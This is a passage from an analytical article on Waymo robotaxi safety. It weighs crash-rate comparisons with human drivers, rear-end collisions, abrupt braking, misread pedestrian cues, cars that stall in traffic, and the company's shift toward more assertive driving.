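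The results for San Francisco differ much more. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate there only 35% below that of human drivers, compared with 76% below in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but counts only injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable. Waymo's weighting probably matters too, since its benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix.

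### Objections to the comparison

One of the main criticisms is that Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes inflates the crash rate for human drivers. By a rough calculation, human drivers would have 2.56 injury crashes per million miles without that allowance, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

The other is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. In a sample of 167 AV crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 44% of those in which someone was in the AV. If every Waymo had carried a passenger and injuries had risen in the same proportion, its rate would have been about 1.04 per million miles, or 72% below the benchmark. With both corrections, the reduction is still 59%. Waymo also points out that crashes in which an airbag deployed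 fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Critics also object to using the average driver as a standard, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Having newer cars does not seem to explain Waymo's better record. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

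Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, argues that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2023, according to The Verge Today. This objection is right about deaths, because Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough to compare death rates, but it is weak for injuries. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, compared with the more than 1,000 predicted by the benchmark, and chance can't explain a difference that large.

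### Good predictions or quick recovery

A low crash rate doesn't show that an automated car's software predicts people well. Suppose two automated cars approach an intersection at 13 m/s, and both wrongly predict that an oncoming driver will wait before turning left. If one starts to brake 0.3 seconds after the driver begins to turn and the other after 1.5 seconds, the first has about 16 m more to stop and may avoid a crash that the second can't. Sensors that cover every direction and the absence of drunk or distracted driving would also lower the crash rate, even if the software's predictions were no better.

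The effect of road choice is also hard to isolate. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the district but not for the time of day, and routing software could avoid awkward turns. Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so the comparison could include companies that don't publish their mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This could mean that driverless cars handle such turns well, make fewer of them, or recover quickly when a prediction fails.

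Jang's result is also less certain than it looks, because a language model sorted the crashes by type from written descriptions and matched the coded data 74% of the time. A cruder check without the model could not confirm the finding once Jang reweighted the human data to resemble the conditions in which AVs drive.

Waymo's cars can request information from remote staff in unusual situations, and the company cites an independent audit of this arrangement. A car whose planner freezes in front of a gesturing pedestrian might therefore start moving again because a remote worker understood the gesture. The crash rates don't show how often this happens.

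### Who hits whom

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved driverless Waymo cars and caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company listed 16 real or simulated rear-end collisions, and in 15 of them the other vehicle struck the Waymo.

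The high share of rear-end collisions among AV crashes might mean that AVs brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them, or it could mean that AVs have very few crashes of other kinds. Waymo's figures are mostly more consistent with the second explanation. Rear-end collisions make up about half of its injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers, but Waymo still has 48% fewer of them per mile than expected from human drivers.

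Most of that 48% reduction seems to come from Waymo's cars rarely running into others. In ordinary traffic, each two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so about 85 of the 169 expected crashes would involve a human driver hit from behind. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead. If the same ratio holds for Waymo's 88 crashes, other vehicles hit its cars in about 78 of them, and its cars would then get hit from behind nearly as often per mile as cars with human drivers.

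Teoh and colleagues found a more favourable result in a smaller, older sample. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. Neither estimate suggests that people run into Waymo's cars unusually often.

Reporting rules inflate the raw crash counts but don't explain why AVs are struck more often than they strike others. Until June 2025, US companies had to report any physical contact, and Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police about only 22% of the reported AV crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. But when Jang applied several stricter definitions of a reportable crash, AVs still struck another vehicle only 0.08 to 0.15 times for each time one struck them, compared with a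 ratio of 1 for human drivers.

### Does unexpected braking contribute?

Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking by checking whether the AV was stationary at the moment of impact. In rear-end crashes, AVs were stationary 52% of the time and human-driven cars 65%, so Jang saw no sign that braking raises the risk. The test is weak because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

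The 48 crashes in Understanding AI's review offer a more direct, though still rough, check. Half happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, so unusual braking isn't needed to explain them. In 13 the Waymo was moving, and in six it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, so braking could have contributed to up to 19. In one, the Waymo had stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle that may not have existed. Most of the others happened while a Waymo was letting a passenger in or out.

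All these descriptions come from Waymo, and an operator's account may not make clear when its own vehicle struck something. In Jang's analysis, the recorded points of contact indicated that the AV was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model recognised only seven of these from the operators' written accounts.

Some crashes suggest a problem with what a car's movements signal to other drivers, as well as with braking. In Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo waiting to turn left moved forward when the light turned green, then stopped for oncoming traffic. The car behind also moved forward and hit it. In another federal report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo started on green, stopped again for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and was also hit from behind. Stopping was right in both cases, but a car that sets off on green leads the driver behind to expect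 it to keep going, and that driver may already be looking elsewhere when it stops. A planner could reduce the risk by waiting to move until the way is clear.

Even so, people make this mistake when the car in front gives them no cue. Platform Aeronaut has a third report, from February 2026, in which a Waymo was waiting at a red light when the car that had stopped behind it drove into it.

Older research links slowing down to rear-end crashes more clearly. In California data, *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found that deceleration raised the odds of a rear-end crash by 49% when the software was driving. But rear-end crashes often begin with the car in front slowing down, whoever is driving, so this alone doesn't show that the AVs braked needlessly.

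Hard braking can also hurt people without causing a crash. Richman (2026, *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox cars injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work. Overall, the evidence suggests that unexpected braking contributes to some rear-end crashes but doesn't explain why they make up a large share of automated-car crashes.

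### Misunderstandings on film

Video can show how an encounter went wrong even when nobody got hurt. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while riding in self-driving cars. One of their examples, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), involved a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car slowed as it approached, and the two adults waved it on. It stopped beside them anyway and stayed for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car started moving and they jumped back onto the pavement.

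Each side missed what the other had communicated. The adults offered to let the car go first, but it didn't respond. By stopping, the car in effect offered to let them cross, then withdrew the offer just as they accepted it. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) points out that people routinely make and accept such offers through movement. A planner that treats a stop only as a way to avoid a collision doesn't account for how people will respond to it.

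The software may have stopped waiting for the family to cross because they had stood still for so long, as the interaction-aware controller tested by Varga and colleagues would have done. Such a rule ends standoffs, but the car may start moving just as the pedestrian does.

A second kind of misunderstanding occurs when the pedestrian and the car each wait for the other to commit. In late 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, filmed himself at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. He took one step off the kerb and stopped to see whether approaching Waymos would yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that more than a dozen drove past. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars weigh "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion.

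The prediction that Fowler would stay put was reasonable, because a person who has stopped after one step looks much like someone who has decided to wait. The prediction was also correct, but he stayed put because the cars didn't slow down. It was self-fulfilling, so training a planner only on such encounters would reveal no error in it. Fowler argues that California law required the cars to stop regardless of the prediction.

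The third case is the police roadblock that a Waymo tried to pass on Highway 280 in November 2026. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger video in which the car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates, and the officers then close the gap. A human driver who edged forward like this would be asking to pass, and the officers clearly refused. The Waymo eventually returned to the line, so it did respond to being blocked.

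Progress since 2023 has been uneven. Waymo's cars now take account of how a pedestrian moves and often keep going where earlier AVs would have stopped, but the recall over officers' hand signals shows that they still have trouble with gestures. The videos can't show how common these failures are, because people are far more likely to film and share an odd encounter than a smooth one.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

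In everyday traffic, the freezing robot problem appears as an AV that blocks the road. San Francisco's transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of reports of stopped cars before California's regulators approved the expansion of robotaxi services in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's cars blocked roads there again during a power cut in December 2025. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* reports that in 2026 a woman waited 50 minutes at a traffic light behind two Waymos that didn't move.

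Many of these stoppages have little to do with predicting what people will do. In March 2026 a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its operating area and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until a tow truck came, according to a passenger's account in Understanding AI. A better model of other drivers would not have got the car moving, but it might have helped the software recognise how much trouble the stop would cause them.

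That trouble can include crashes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 m past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it in just over two minutes. The fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane, and the pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto the road below. Two of the pickup's passengers complained of back pain.

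Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes like this one because it covers only surface streets and only collisions that involve contact with the Waymo. The human benchmark has the same gap because police data don't include vehicles that nobody hit. But if AVs stop in dangerous places more often than people do, the 82% reduction overstates their benefit to other road users.

Jang's data contain another possible sign of the problem. In same-direction sideswipes, the AV was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. The AV may have stopped in time to make the collision milder, or it may have been standing where others had to squeeze past, but we can't tell which from the crash type alone.

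Stopping is the standard fallback when an AV can't continue. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that this is too passive for cities, and that AVs should be able to interact with the people around them to get out of such situations.

### Do people take advantage?

There is much less evidence that people exploit cautious AVs than the theory might suggest. In the clearest deliberate act in Understanding AI's review, an SUV driver cut in front of a Waymo, waited until it stopped, and then reversed into it twice. That driver seems to have wanted a collision, whereas someone exploiting an AV's caution relies on it to prevent one.

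Only three of the 78 serious crashes involved another car turning left in front of a Waymo. If drivers routinely turned across the path of AVs because they expected them to brake, some would misjudge the turn and crash. The low number is only weak evidence that drivers don't do this routinely, because crash counts omit cases where the AV braked in time. To measure the behavior, researchers would need to compare how often people cut in front of AVs and similar human-driven cars on the same streets.

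Fowler's test is also evidence against the crossing game's assumption that pedestrians can rely on an AV to stop. People in San Francisco who have seen Waymos drive past an occupied crosswalk have good reason to wait.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo has deliberately made its cars less deferential. Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, said it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said that this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, for example, as a human driver would.

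Waymo also argues that assertiveness makes its cars more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. This is plausible at a four-way stop, where other drivers can't tell when a car that waits past its turn will go. It is less convincing at crosswalks. William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Another pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo surprised him by starting to accelerate as soon as he was past the front of it. Both cars may have predicted correctly that the person would keep walking, but the pedestrians could not have known that.

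Some passengers prefer the change. One had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car. She told Bindley that she now takes Waymos downtown without hesitation, although they sometimes pass other cars more closely than a person would.

An assertive AV depends more on its predictions than a cautious one does, so any weakness in them should cause more crashes. The peer-reviewed study, which appeared as a preprint in May 2025, provides a baseline. Waymo drove almost four-fifths of its 271.3 million miles after the period the study covers.

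| Injury crashes compared with human drivers | First 56.7 million miles | All miles to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | −96% | −96% |
| Pedestrian | −92% | −93% |
| Cyclist | −82% | −86% |
| Motorcycle | −82% | −82% |
| Side impact | −74% | −82% |

The reductions have stayed about the same over the most recent miles. At the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 83% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers. If the benchmark stayed the same, the June 2026 totals imply reductions of roughly 82% for injury crashes and 80% for airbag crashes over the following 100 million miles.

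This is reassuring but can't isolate the effect of assertiveness. Waymo changed its driving gradually, through regular updates that also altered other parts of the software, and it added new areas during the same period. Better sensing or faster braking could have prevented enough crashes to offset any that bolder driving caused. Injury counts also leave out the pedestrian whom a Waymo startled at the crosswalk, or a driver who had to brake to let a Waymo in.
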